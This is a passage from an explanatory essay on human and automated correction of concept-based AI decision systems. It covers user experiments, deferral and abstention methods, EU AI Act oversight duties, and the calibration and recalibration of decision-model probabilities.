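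Supporters of automation can reply that the shop should give the supplier's warning to the language model, which moves it from *z* into *x*. That works for anything someone has thought to write down, but not for what an experienced clerk or radiologist has never put into words or can learn only by going to look, as when a doctor examines the knee itself as well as the x-ray. The credit analysts had this kind of advantage when they named three factors that a language model had missed.

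An expert may also notice that a question is the wrong one to ask. Suppose a shop asks whether a customer caused the damage to her kettle, because it doesn't want to pay for carelessness. She cleaned the kettle with the descaling powder that the manual recommends, and the powder ate through the base. The literal answer is yes, so an overseer who checks answers one at a time will leave it alone, even though the customer was following instructions. A capable language model might also detect that the question doesn't fit its purpose, but setting the question aside means deciding what the shop's policy is for, and somebody at the shop has to have the authority to do that.

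The last part of the argument is about responsibility. If the shop wrongly refuses a claim, a clerk can explain the refusal, apologise for it and lose her job over it. A language model bears none of these consequences, so the responsibility passes to whoever decided to use it, who may never have seen the case. But a clerk who has four seconds per claim and no power to change the result is not a safeguard either, because she only takes the blame for errors she cannot prevent.

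This evidence shows that an expert could correct a system well, but not whether real experts would. The experts in the knee, bird and robot experiments were simulated, so experiments with people are needed to measure how many wrong answers they notice.

### What people did when they could change the answers

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 705 participants and 6,959 judgements in all. In the first, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten cases and received no feedback.

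A system had judged the same cases using six yes/no questions. The email questions covered features such as time pressure and requests for a reply, and the bird questions covered features such as a striped chest or a white throat. The researchers gave some participants no support and showed others only the system's decision. A third group saw the decision and the six answers. A fourth group could also click on an answer to reverse it and see whether the system's decision changed. The participant always made the final decision, so the experiments tested decision support, not automation. The researchers chose the cases so that the system was right on eight of each person's ten.

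| Share of cases judged correctly (%) | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 76 | 73 |
| People who saw the system's decision | 81 | 79 |
| People who saw the decision and the answers | 83 | 82 |
| People who could also change the answers | 83 | 83 |
| The system alone, by design | 80 | 80 |

With the emails, all three kinds of support were better than none, but they did not differ reliably from one another. With the birds, the two groups that saw the answers did reliably better than the unaided group, but the group that saw only the decision did not. The differences among the three supported groups were again small enough to be due to chance.

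The answers mattered more when the system was wrong about an email. People who saw the answers but could not change them judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the decision. The group that could change the answers fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. People with no support did about as well as the first group, so seeing the answers seems to have protected people from a bad recommendation more than it improved their judgement. In the bird experiment, the clear benefit came when the system was right. Unaided people judged 74% of those photographs correctly, compared with 85% to 90% for the three supported groups.

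Bogani and colleagues also recorded what the people in the fourth group did with the answers.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right answers that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on cases where they changed an answer | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on cases where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |
| People who never changed an answer | 36% | 35% |

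People clearly targeted wrong answers, especially those about birds. Some of the clicks on right answers may not have been mistakes, because the instructions invited people to explore how the decision responded. But participants left about three quarters of the wrong answers about emails and two thirds of those about birds unchanged, even though the instructions asked them to fix any answer they disagreed with, including when they accepted the decision. More than a third of participants never changed an answer. If they saw as many wrong answers as everyone else, the rest changed roughly 34% of the wrong answers about emails and 51% of those about birds.

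In the bird experiment, using the feature was associated with better decisions. When the researchers excluded people who never changed an answer, accuracy in the fourth group rose to 86%, compared with 79% among those who saw only the decision, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The people who used the feature may simply have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion produced no comparable gain in the email experiment.

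### Why correction helped with birds and not with emails

The researchers conclude that correction is most likely to help when people find the task hard, when the questions have clear answers, and when people actively use the chance to change the answers. Their data support the second condition well. Two of the researchers independently answered the six questions for every case in the experiments, and they agreed 90% of the time about the birds but only 74% of the time about the emails. Language models produced the reference answers for the emails from experts' examples, so some of the "wrong" answers that participants left alone may have been defensible.

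Another possible explanation is that correcting the email system's answers could not have improved its accuracy much, whoever made the corrections. With the reference answers to all six questions, the system's rule classified 93% of 1,000 test emails correctly, compared with 92.3% with its own answers. Nearly all the remaining mistakes had other causes, such as a question missing from the list. The bird system had more room to improve, with 81.4% accuracy using its own answers and 100% using the true ones, although the test included only 59 photographs. The emails that participants saw came from a selected pool, where the scope for correction may have been different. Still, anyone planning to pay for expert correction should first measure how accurate the system is when given the correct answers, since this requires only a set of cases with known answers.

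The two experiments differed in how familiar the task was, how clear the questions were, and how much a correct set of answers could achieve, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

They also provide little evidence about experts. Bogani and colleagues recruited members of the British public through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and removed information that the system did not use. For instance, they deleted the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud and people could have relied on it while ignoring the system. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the six answers, but it also removed most of *z*, the starting point of the argument for experts. A bank's fraud investigator who could see the address and remembered last week's scam might do far better than these participants. An earlier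 experiment that Bogani and colleagues discuss involved people with expertise in dermatology, but it had no group that worked unaided and none that saw only the system's decision, so it could not separate the effect of correcting answers from the effect of having any help.

### Making each correction go further

If experts are scarce and leave many wrong answers uncorrected, it makes sense to get more from the corrections they do make. Researchers have tried spreading a correction to other answers in the same case, reusing it in later cases, and letting the expert explain it in words.

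Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*. On the standard collection of bird photographs, an ordinary system needed 13 corrections per picture to raise accuracy from about 68% to 90%. One reason is that the system treats each correction in isolation. If an expert confirms that a bird has a white wing, a white belly becomes more likely too, but the system doesn't update its answer about the belly.

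Their remedy, concept realignment, adds a small neural network, *v*, between the corrected answers and the decision rule. Let *a* be the list of answers after the expert's corrections, and *S* the set of questions she has corrected. The realigned answer to question *k* is

*u*ₖ = *a*ₖ if *k* is in *S*, and *v*ₖ(*a*) otherwise.

The network thus never overwrites the expert, but it may revise any answer she has not checked. To train it, the researchers simulate an expert who repeatedly replaces the least certain answer, the one closest to 0.5, with the true one. After each replacement, they compare the network's output with the full set of true answers and adjust the network to reduce the difference. Training needs no data beyond the answers that researchers already use to build such systems, and a developer can add the network to a finished system without retraining the rest.

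Realignment also improves the choice of what to ask the expert next. Once the system has inferred a white belly from the white wing, the belly is no longer among its least certain answers, so the expert can use her next correction on something unrelated. Singhi and colleagues found that realignment reduced the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy across collections of birds, other animals and celebrity faces, in some settings by more than 70%.

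However, the simulated expert always gave the true answer. When a real expert makes a mistake, realignment will spread it to related answers. Realignment also relies on which answers usually go together, but people often need an expert for cases that break the usual pattern. If the clerk changes one answer because of the faulty batch, a network trained on old claims may change two others to answers that would have been right last year but are wrong now.

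*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) presents CB2M, a method that reuses a person's corrections in later cases, so the refund shop's overseer would have to deal with a dropped lid only once. Each time a person corrects a case, the program stores the correction along with the answerer's internal representation of the case, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. When a new case arrives, the program finds the closest stored mistake and applies the old correction if the two cases are similar enough. Otherwise, it leaves the answers alone.

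The results depend on how similar a new case must be to a corrected one before the system reuses the correction. If the limit is too strict, useful corrections go unused, but if it is too loose, the system applies the correction about the lid to customers who really did drop their kettles. Steinmann and colleagues set the limit as loose as they can without letting the reused corrections lower accuracy on cases with known outcomes.

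On altered versions of the bird photographs, CB2M raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. The gain came from a small group of photographs that resembled stored mistakes. The original system named the right species in only 5% of these, and reusing the corrections raised that to 88.7%. This implies that the memory acted on about one photograph in twenty. Retraining the system on the corrections gave higher overall accuracy, 74.7%, but takes more computing. On a harder task with coloured digits, retraining reached 88.1%, compared with 74.9% for CB2M.

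The program can also use the memory to flag a new case for expert review when it lies close to several stored mistakes, without guessing at the correction. This use may matter more to a busy expert. The corrections in these experiments came from the true labels, but the program would store a person's mistaken correction like any other and retrieve it whenever a similar case appeared.

Both methods still limit the expert to the questions on the list. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by replacing the decision rule with a language model. An ordinary system first detects the features and suggests the most likely categories. The language model then receives the features as words, along with worked examples and a description of each suggested category, and chooses one. An expert who disagrees with its choice can type a reply.

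In their example, the system looks at a crested auklet, a small seabird, and wrongly records its eye and bill as black. The language model concludes that it is a rhinoceros auklet. The overseer can correct the error in three ways. She can say that the eye is white and the bill orange-red, which is ordinary answer correction. She can mention a feather that curves forward from the head, although no question asks about one. Or she can tell the model to compare the whole set of features with the examples instead of relying on one or two. Each reply leads to the right species. The clerk needed the second kind of reply when the shop's question about damage did not fit the case.

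Even before anyone intervened, using the language model as the rule raised accuracy on the birds from 75.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of an ordinary neural network, though it made no real difference on a collection of blood cells. The evidence about corrections is weaker because, for collections without recorded answers, a second language model acted as the overseer, and He, Zhu and colleagues told it the true category. Within five of its interventions, Chat-CBM overtook conventional systems that had learned from all the training images. This shows that an overseer who already knows the right decision can steer the system to it. A real overseer doesn't have that knowledge, and could presumably also steer the system into a mistake easily.

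Using a language model to weigh the answers also makes the effect of a correction harder to predict. With the shop's table of points, anyone can work out what a corrected answer will do. A language model gives the overseer more freedom in what she can say, but the effect of her correction depends on how the model interprets it, and the explanation it writes may not describe how it reached the decision.

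### What European law asks of an overseer

For some systems, the choice between a human and an automated overseer is partly a legal matter. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as "high-risk". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The class includes software that filters job applications, but probably not a shop's refund system.

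The duty is in Article 14. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
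- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, have a related duty to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

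As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, both start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, as confirmed by the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, less than a week before the Act's general starting date.

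A language model, however accurate, could not serve as the overseer by itself under these rules, because both articles give that role to natural persons. The text doesn't forbid a language model from correcting answers inside a high-risk system, but the model would then be part of what people oversee, and they would have to be able to understand its limits and reverse its corrections. Article 14 requires a person to check every decision only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The most natural inference is that oversight of other systems can mean monitoring the system as a whole and stepping in when necessary.

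*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software reads applications, scores them and draws up a shortlist, while human recruiters make the final decision for the sake of accountability and compliance. This arrangement is cautious, but it leaves open what counts as final. One recruitment marketplace's software cuts 6,000 candidates to 2,000, so 4,000 people lose their chance before any recruiter makes a decision. Punzi and colleagues also warn that a company building on another firm's model may not get the technical information it needs to show that it complies, and that the organisation using the system may then struggle to oversee it. This warning applies directly to decision models, which developers buy as a service.

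There is no settled way for an authority to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist would record that the system in the bird experiment let people change its answers, but an experiment would show that a third of those people never did.

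### Do people rely on the system too much?

The usual objection to human overseers is that they defer to the machine and stop paying attention. Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of this danger, and the participants in both experiments were. The instructions told everyone who had the system's help that it could make mistakes and that trusting it blindly would make them less accurate, and the researchers promised a £5 bonus to the five most accurate people in each group. Even so, people who saw only the system's decision accepted 45% of its wrong decisions about emails. Deference doesn't explain all of these errors, since unaided people also misjudged many of the same emails. But people who received the same warning and could also read the six answers accepted only 32%, so having something specific to check reduced errors that the warning alone had not prevented.

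Supporters of human correction can fairly cite this as evidence for question-based systems. Participants who changed answers were less inclined than those who saw only the decision to agree that the system could outperform a novice, but the other seven questions about trust showed no difference. When the system's answers about a bird were wrong but its decision was right, people who could not change the answers seemed to become more likely to reject the decision, a pattern not seen among people who could change them.

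Attention is harder to judge from these experiments, because ten cases are too few to tire anyone. In the bird study, 196 of the 551 people recruited failed at least one attention check. Of these, 130 had no support, 38 saw only the decision, 19 saw the answers and 9 could change them. Bogani and colleagues suggest that so many in the unaided group failed because the checks were hidden in on-screen text they had little reason to read, so the counts may not show that having answers to correct keeps people alert. Everyone who failed was excluded, so the accuracy figures describe people who were paying attention. A clerk on her three-hundredth claim of the day may do worse, and Steinmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost focus when they had to give the same feedback repeatedly.

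The figures suggest that people also made the opposite mistake of overturning correct decisions, which the objection does not account for. People who saw the answers judged 83% of all the emails correctly but only 68% of those that the system got wrong. They therefore judged about 87% correctly when the system was right, which means they overturned about 13% of its correct decisions. This did little harm in the experiment, because the researchers had made one case in five a system error. In ordinary use, the email system was wrong only 7.7% of the time. If people treated 1,000 ordinary emails the same way, they would correct about 52 of the 77 wrong decisions and wrongly overturn about 122 of the 923 right ones, and accuracy would fall from 92% to about 85%.

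This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately included difficult emails. The same calculation for the bird system, which made more mistakes, gives a gain of about two points, or five if everyone had behaved like the people who used the correction feature. A human overseer is therefore most useful where the system is often wrong. With an accurate system, the overseer may help more by reviewing only the doubtful cases, provided that something can reliably identify them.

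## The case for dividing the work by confidence

A question-based system attaches a probability to every answer, so its output may show which cases are doubtful. Supporters of dividing the work would let the system decide alone when its confidence is high. When its confidence is low, a person would answer one or two questions, chosen because they could change the decision, and the system would apply its rule to the corrected list of answers.

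Dividing the work by confidence could keep much of the benefit of human correction with a fraction of the human effort. In the email experiment, people who saw every case overturned about one in eight correct decisions. A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases has fewer correct decisions to wrongly overturn, and she can spend minutes on a claim instead of seconds. An ordinary classifier can also defer cases, but the reviewer must then judge each one from scratch. With a list of questions, she can settle a single point, and different people can settle different points.

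### The abstention band and the choice of question

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure. Let *p* be the system's probability that the right decision is yes. The developer picks a threshold, τ, between 0 and 0.5. The system decides no if *p* is below τ and yes if *p* is above 1 − τ. It defers if *p* is in the range between, called the abstention band. With τ = 0.05, the system decides alone only when *p* is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

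If *p* is calibrated, the system will be right in at least a fraction 1 − τ of the cases it decides. This follows almost directly from the assumption of calibration. With τ = 0.05, every case that gets a yes has a *p* above 0.95, so more than 95% of those cases really are yeses. The same holds for the noes, so the system is right in at least 95% of all the cases it decides.

To calculate *p*, the system has to carry its doubts about the answers through to the decision. The refund shop's table of points did not do this. It turned a 0.70 chance that the customer had caused the damage into a plain yes and discarded the other 0.30. Joren and colleagues instead apply the rule to every possible combination of answers and average the results:

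*p* = Σ *h*(*c*) × P(*c*).

The sum is over all combinations of answers *c*, *h*(*c*) is the rule's probability of a yes for that combination, and P(*c*) is the product of the probabilities of the answers in it. Four yes/no questions have 16 combinations, but 27 have about 134 million, so for long lists the system averages over a random sample of combinations. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers for a given case are independent of each other.

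When *p* falls inside the band, the system scores each unchecked question. In the version that Skirzyński and colleagues use, the score of question *k* is

*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) × |*p*(*k* = yes) − *p*(*k* = no)| / cost of checking *k*,

where *q*ₖ is the probability that the answer is yes. The first factor measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 when the answer is a coin toss and zero when it is certain. The second is the difference the answer would make to the decision. Joren and colleagues square that difference, and they charge the cost to an overall budget instead of dividing by it.

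A person checks the question with the highest score, and the system replaces its answer with theirs and recalculates *p*. This repeats until *p* leaves the band, no remaining question could change *p*, or the correction budget for the case runs out.

### One case by hand

Suppose the shop wants 95% of its automatic decisions to be right, so τ = 0.05, and every check costs the same. In the kettle case, if the customer caused the damage, the total cannot exceed 1 point, so the shop refuses whatever the other answers are. If she did not, the shop pays unless the photograph shows no damage or she has both claimed late and had too many refunds. The chance of payment in that case is 0.95 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.05) = 0.949. The chance that she did not cause the damage is 0.30, so the overall chance of payment is *p* = 0.30 × 0.949 = 0.285, well inside the band.

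| Question | Probability of yes | Uncertainty | Effect on *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim within 30 days? | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| Damage in the photograph? | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.300 | 0.0142 |
| Customer caused the damage? | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.949 | 0.1993 |
| More than two refunds this year? | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |

The clerk therefore checks whether the customer caused the damage. She finds that the customer did not, which raises *p* to 0.949, just short of 0.95. The photograph now has the highest score. She looks at it and confirms the crack, which raises *p* to 0.999, so the shop pays. With a 90% target, the first check would have been enough. Had she found that the customer did cause the damage, *p* would have fallen to zero and the shop would have refused at once. The order of the checks would change only if finding out who caused the damage cost more than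 14 times as much as looking at the photograph.

Like any other way of correcting answers, the band cannot make up for a missing question, such as the one about clearance stock.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and work saved

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, with or without a person's help on individual questions. Selective accuracy is the share of those decisions that are right. A system can raise its selective accuracy by deciding fewer cases, so neither figure means much without the other.

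Skirzyński and colleagues add a measure of what the arrangement saves:

work saved = coverage − average share of the questions that a person checks.

Suppose the shop's system decides 60 of every 100 claims alone, and the clerk checks one of the four questions on each of the other 40. If her checks settle 25 of those claims, coverage is 85%, but the checks use 40 × ¼ = 10 points of that, so the work saved is 75%. If her checks settle none, the work saved is 50%, less than the 60% the shop would save by having her review all 40 claims in full without the checks.

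Joren and colleagues measured coverage on several collections of images. For pictures of flycatchers with τ = 0.05, an ordinary question-based system decided 26.9% of cases on its own and 46.2% when a simulated person checked questions at random, within a budget of 20%. Carrying the uncertainty through to the decision raised this to 63.5%, and choosing which questions to check by score raised it to 84.6%. For melanoma, the full procedure decided 52.9% of cases, compared with 8.6% for the ordinary system with random checks. The gaps between possible percentages imply test sets of only about 50 and 70 images, so these figures are imprecise. On a second skin-cancer task, the full procedure decided no cases at τ = 0.05 and 39% at τ = 0.1.

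Joren and colleagues also warn that abstention may widen differences between groups. A system could decide quickly for applicants who resemble its training cases and make everyone else wait for a human.

### The Sudoku experiment

For a larger test, Skirzyński and colleagues generated images of 1,000 completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid, with handwritten digits and the small pencilled candidates that players leave in the corners of cells. The system decided whether a board was valid by answering, for each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks, whether it contained every digit exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 answers are yes. The researchers set a target of 99% selective accuracy and repeated the experiment ten times.

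| | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box network: coverage | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Question-based system: coverage with no checks | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Work saved with up to one check per deferred board | 81.0% | 63.2% |
| Work saved with up to three checks | 81.9% | 66.6% |
| Work saved with up to 27 checks | 74.5% | 66.6% |

The black-box network, which judged validity directly without answering the questions, almost never reached the confidence that the target required. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is because it had to learn the whole validity rule at once, while the question-based system learned separately to check each line and to combine the results. The large difference between the systems supports dividing the work, although most of the gap appears before a human has checked anything.

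On sharp images, the checks added little. The work saved peaked at three checks per deferred board, about two points above no checks, which is within the noise. Running all 27 checks reduced the work saved, because 42% of the deferred boards stayed in the band even when every answer was correct. The system had learned its rule from examples, and it gave a board with two broken constraints an 89% chance of being valid. If a developer knows the rule and codes it directly, 27 correct answers always determine whether a board is valid.

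The checks helped more on blurred images. The work saved peaked at eight checks per deferred board, about 12 points higher than with no checks, but it stayed below the level for sharp images. Blurring lowered the accuracy of individual answers only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but because each board depends on 27 answers, the share of boards with at least one wrong answer rose from 25% to 59%. When many answers must all be right, small errors add up, so the system needs a wider margin of doubt. Without checks, and with a target of 95% instead of 99%, it decided 94.8% of the sharp boards and 77.4% of the blurred ones.

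The simulated person in this experiment always gave the true answer, as in Joren and colleagues' tests, so the benefit of the checks is a best case. Sudoku also suits the method unusually well, because the answers to the questions fully determine the decision. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to apply to work such as checking that a form is complete, where many conditions must also all be met, but they caution that the savings on real data may be smaller.

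### Deferring to an expert who makes mistakes

An abstention band sends a doubtful question to a person even if she is worse at it than the system. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this with a technique called learning to defer, in which the system learns from records of the expert's answers as well as the true ones. Each question gets one extra possible output, "defer", and so does the final decision. Training aims to minimise a loss that adds up, over all the questions and the decision:

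- 1 if the system answers and is wrong;
- λ if it defers, plus 1 if the expert is then wrong.

λ is the penalty for a request for help, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. With λ = 0.05, twenty requests carry the same total penalty as one error.

The system should therefore defer a question when its own chance of error exceeds the expert's chance of error plus λ. In the kettle case, the answer about who caused the damage had a 0.30 chance of being wrong. If the clerk gets such questions wrong 10% of the time and λ = 0.05, the sum is 0.15, which is less than 0.30, so the system should ask her. If she is wrong 40% of the time, the system should keep its own answer, even though it is unsure. The same rule would apply if the expert were a language model with a known rate of error on each question.

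No practical method can minimise this loss directly, so Pugnana and colleagues minimise a smoother substitute. They prove that, under certain conditions, the solution that minimises the substitute also minimises the original loss. One condition is that the parts of the system that answer different questions share no adjustable parameters.

When a simulated expert was always right and asking it carried almost no penalty, the system handed over every decision. As the penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the share of decisions the system made itself rose from 30% to 83%. In a test on everyday photographs, the list of questions could not separate some categories, such as deer and cats. Handing over a whole decision partly makes up for a missing question. With no penalty for asking, a system that could defer both questions and final decisions reached 98.4% accuracy while making 82% of the final decisions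 itself. Versions that could defer only one or the other reached 91% to 92%.

The results were less favourable for the bird photographs, where letting the system pass individual questions to a fallible expert brought no advantage over letting it pass on only the final decision. The researchers simulated this expert from the doubts that the original annotators had recorded about each feature. In one picture of a sparrow, the system deferred five of 112 questions, all about features partly hidden by grass or the bird's pose. Some of the expert's answers were wrong, but they still led to the right species, which the system alone would have missed.

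This approach also has practical limits. The loss counts a mistake on every question equally, whether or not it could change the decision, while the safeguard's score accounts for the mistake's effect on the decision. The approach also needs a record of how the particular expert answers, so when the shop replaces its clerk, the estimate of her errors goes out of date.

### Why calibration depends on the user's cases

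The main objection to dividing the work is that all these methods rely on the system's probabilities, which may be overconfident. Suppose the answerer had returned 0.97, not 0.70, for the question about who caused the damage. Then *p* would have been 0.03 × 0.949 = 0.028, and the shop would have refused the customer's refund without asking a person. If answers at that level are right only 82% of the time, the real chance that the shop should pay is about 0.17. Underconfidence does less harm, since it only sends people questions they did not need to answer.

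TypeSafe advertises calibrated probabilities for Jev. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no vendor can promise this for somebody else's cases. In symbols, calibration requires that

P(*Y* = 1 | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

Whether this is true depends on which cases receive that number, and so on the user's mix of cases. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mail. If they send Jev the same message and question, they get the same probability, because Jev has no information about the rest of their mail. The number can therefore be right on average for one company and wrong for the other.

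Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an answer of 0.70 is calibrated for a shop where customers caused the damage in half of all claims. The evidence behind that answer multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Another shop sells sturdier goods to more careful people, and customers caused the damage in one claim in ten. There, the same evidence turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 0.26 to 1, so the right probability is 0.21.

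Molas also cites an informal test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads, an error that differences between users cannot explain. He concludes that Jev is useful for ranking cases, and that developers should treat its outputs as scores until they have checked them. His title overstates the argument, which shows that one set of numbers cannot suit every user but does not show how far off they are for any particular user.

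### How well calibrated decision models are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and, for each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An error of 0.10 means stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

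Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev on five public collections of labelled text. Two of them involved identifying what a user wanted from a digital assistant, and on one of these Jev's calibration error was at most 0.020. The error was 0.095 on the tone of financial news and 0.279 on hate speech. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of the hate-speech examples, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. If a shop automatically accepted answers with at least 90% confidence on such a question, about a third of them would be wrong.

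They also tested the mechanism behind Molas's argument by resampling the test cases to make some categories more common and others rarer. Averaged over 2,000 changes, Jev's calibration error grew by at most one point more than that of a classifier trained on the task. For the models they tested, changes in the mix mattered less than the calibration error that was already there. Molas's advice to measure calibration on one's own data therefore holds, but the kind of question seems to matter more than the mix of cases. The experiment changed only how common each category was, whereas real customers may also start writing about new things in new ways.

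*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a median accuracy of about 82% for Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, which again suggests overconfidence. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, compared Jev's answers about Texas police reports of car crashes with 2,416 human judgements and found that its probabilities needed correcting. They also ran two larger language models on the same records. One was calibrated without correction and the other was not, so they advise auditing each model separately.

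Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so it cannot represent a chance of one in a thousand. Some events in the crash reports were rarer than one in a hundred, the smallest step it can report. Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the task. Rescaling cannot recover those answers, because any multiple of zero is zero.

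### Setting a threshold

For some purposes, a model's scores don't need to be calibrated. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha and Husain (2026) ran six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, which people had already labelled as containing a failure or not. By default, these services flag a log when its score is 0.50 or more. The paper gives the example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every good log 0.10. The default threshold would miss every failure, but a threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups without error because the model ranks every failure above every good log.

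Saha and Husain recommend choosing the threshold on labelled examples. The developer first decides how much precision (the share of flagged cases that are real failures) and recall (the share of failures that get flagged) the job requires. They then try thresholds on four fifths of the examples and measure the result on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth has served as the test. When Saha and Husain required at least 80% for both, only three of the six models, those from Perplexity and OpenAI and the larger of two from Liquid, had a threshold that met the requirement. The test used only 100 logs, so a few different labels could have changed which models passed.

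A threshold on a single question needs only a good ranking. The safeguard also needs calibrated probabilities, because it multiplies probabilities from different questions and compares their scores to decide what a person should check. If a score of 0.90 means 90% for one question and 67% for another, the safeguard will send the person to the wrong question.

Joren and colleagues offer a way to reduce this dependence. The developer can treat *p* as just a score and choose τ on labelled cases so that the decisions outside the band reach the target accuracy. The accuracy of the automatic decisions then depends on whether the labelled cases resemble the ones the shop will receive, and errors in the individual probabilities only waste some of the clerk's time.

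### Recalibrating on a small sample

The reply to the objection is that a user can measure the miscalibration and correct it. People answer the system's questions for a sample of the user's own cases, and a simple statistical model learns how to convert the stated probabilities into accurate ones. In Platt scaling, a common choice, the corrected probability is

σ(*a* × ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *b*),

where *s* is the stated probability, σ is the function from the logistic regression described earlier, and the sample determines *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, a stated 0.90 becomes 0.75. Temperature scaling is simpler still and fits only one number, which pulls all the probabilities towards the middle or pushes them away from it.

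Molas suggests that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. In the study of crash reports, recalibration on the human judgements reduced Jev's calibration error by a factor of 3.3, from 0.0231 to 0.0069, according to figures quoted in Islam (2026), *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. Islam's article reports a vendor test on much smaller samples, published by the software company Verne. In that test, answers that Jev gave with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the typical calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059 with 50 labelled messages and to 0.058 with 400. The method therefore needed few examples, but it left more than half of the error in place.

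Labels seem necessary for good calibration. Iqbal and colleagues also tried a correction that uses no labels and instead estimates how common each category is from the model's own predictions. It lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, but recalibration on labelled cases lowered it far more.

Recalibration makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't improve the answers. On hate speech, it would turn many of Jev's confident answers into doubtful ones and send most of them to a person. A team in that position might do better to use its labels to train a classifier instead, since one trained on just 100 to 250 labelled examples overtook Jev on this task. On one of the collections of assistant requests, however, the trained classifier did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set of almost 15,000 examples.

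The correction can also fail. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a recipe for the open decision model Laya, cites a Turkish model for which temperature scaling reduced the error on the fitting sample but raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 on new support questions. The people who label the sample also make mistakes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) tests methods that estimate each annotator's error rate and adjust for it. On four collections of people's financial, mortgage and health care records, the adjusted form of Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error on all four, but the adjusted form of temperature scaling increased it on one.

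### From a good estimate to a promise

Even a fair sample can yield an unreliable threshold if the threshold is simply the lowest confidence level at which the sample's answers were 95% right. With many candidate levels, this obvious method tends to select one that did well by chance in that sample. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested the method in 190 evaluations of Jev and Laya, using new cases from the same source as the sample. In 147 of them, the threshold missed the promised accuracy more often than allowed. A stricter method called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if the sample gives strong statistical evidence that it meets the target, stayed within the allowed rate of misses in all 190.

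Under one rule that Brom and Weigang examined, a user needs at least 58 accepted answers, all of them correct, to be 95% sure that accuracy is at least 95%. This is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ is no more than 0.05. For 99% accuracy at the same confidence level, the minimum is 298. The Sudoku researchers chose their thresholds on 200 boards, so 99% was a target in that experiment, not a guarantee.

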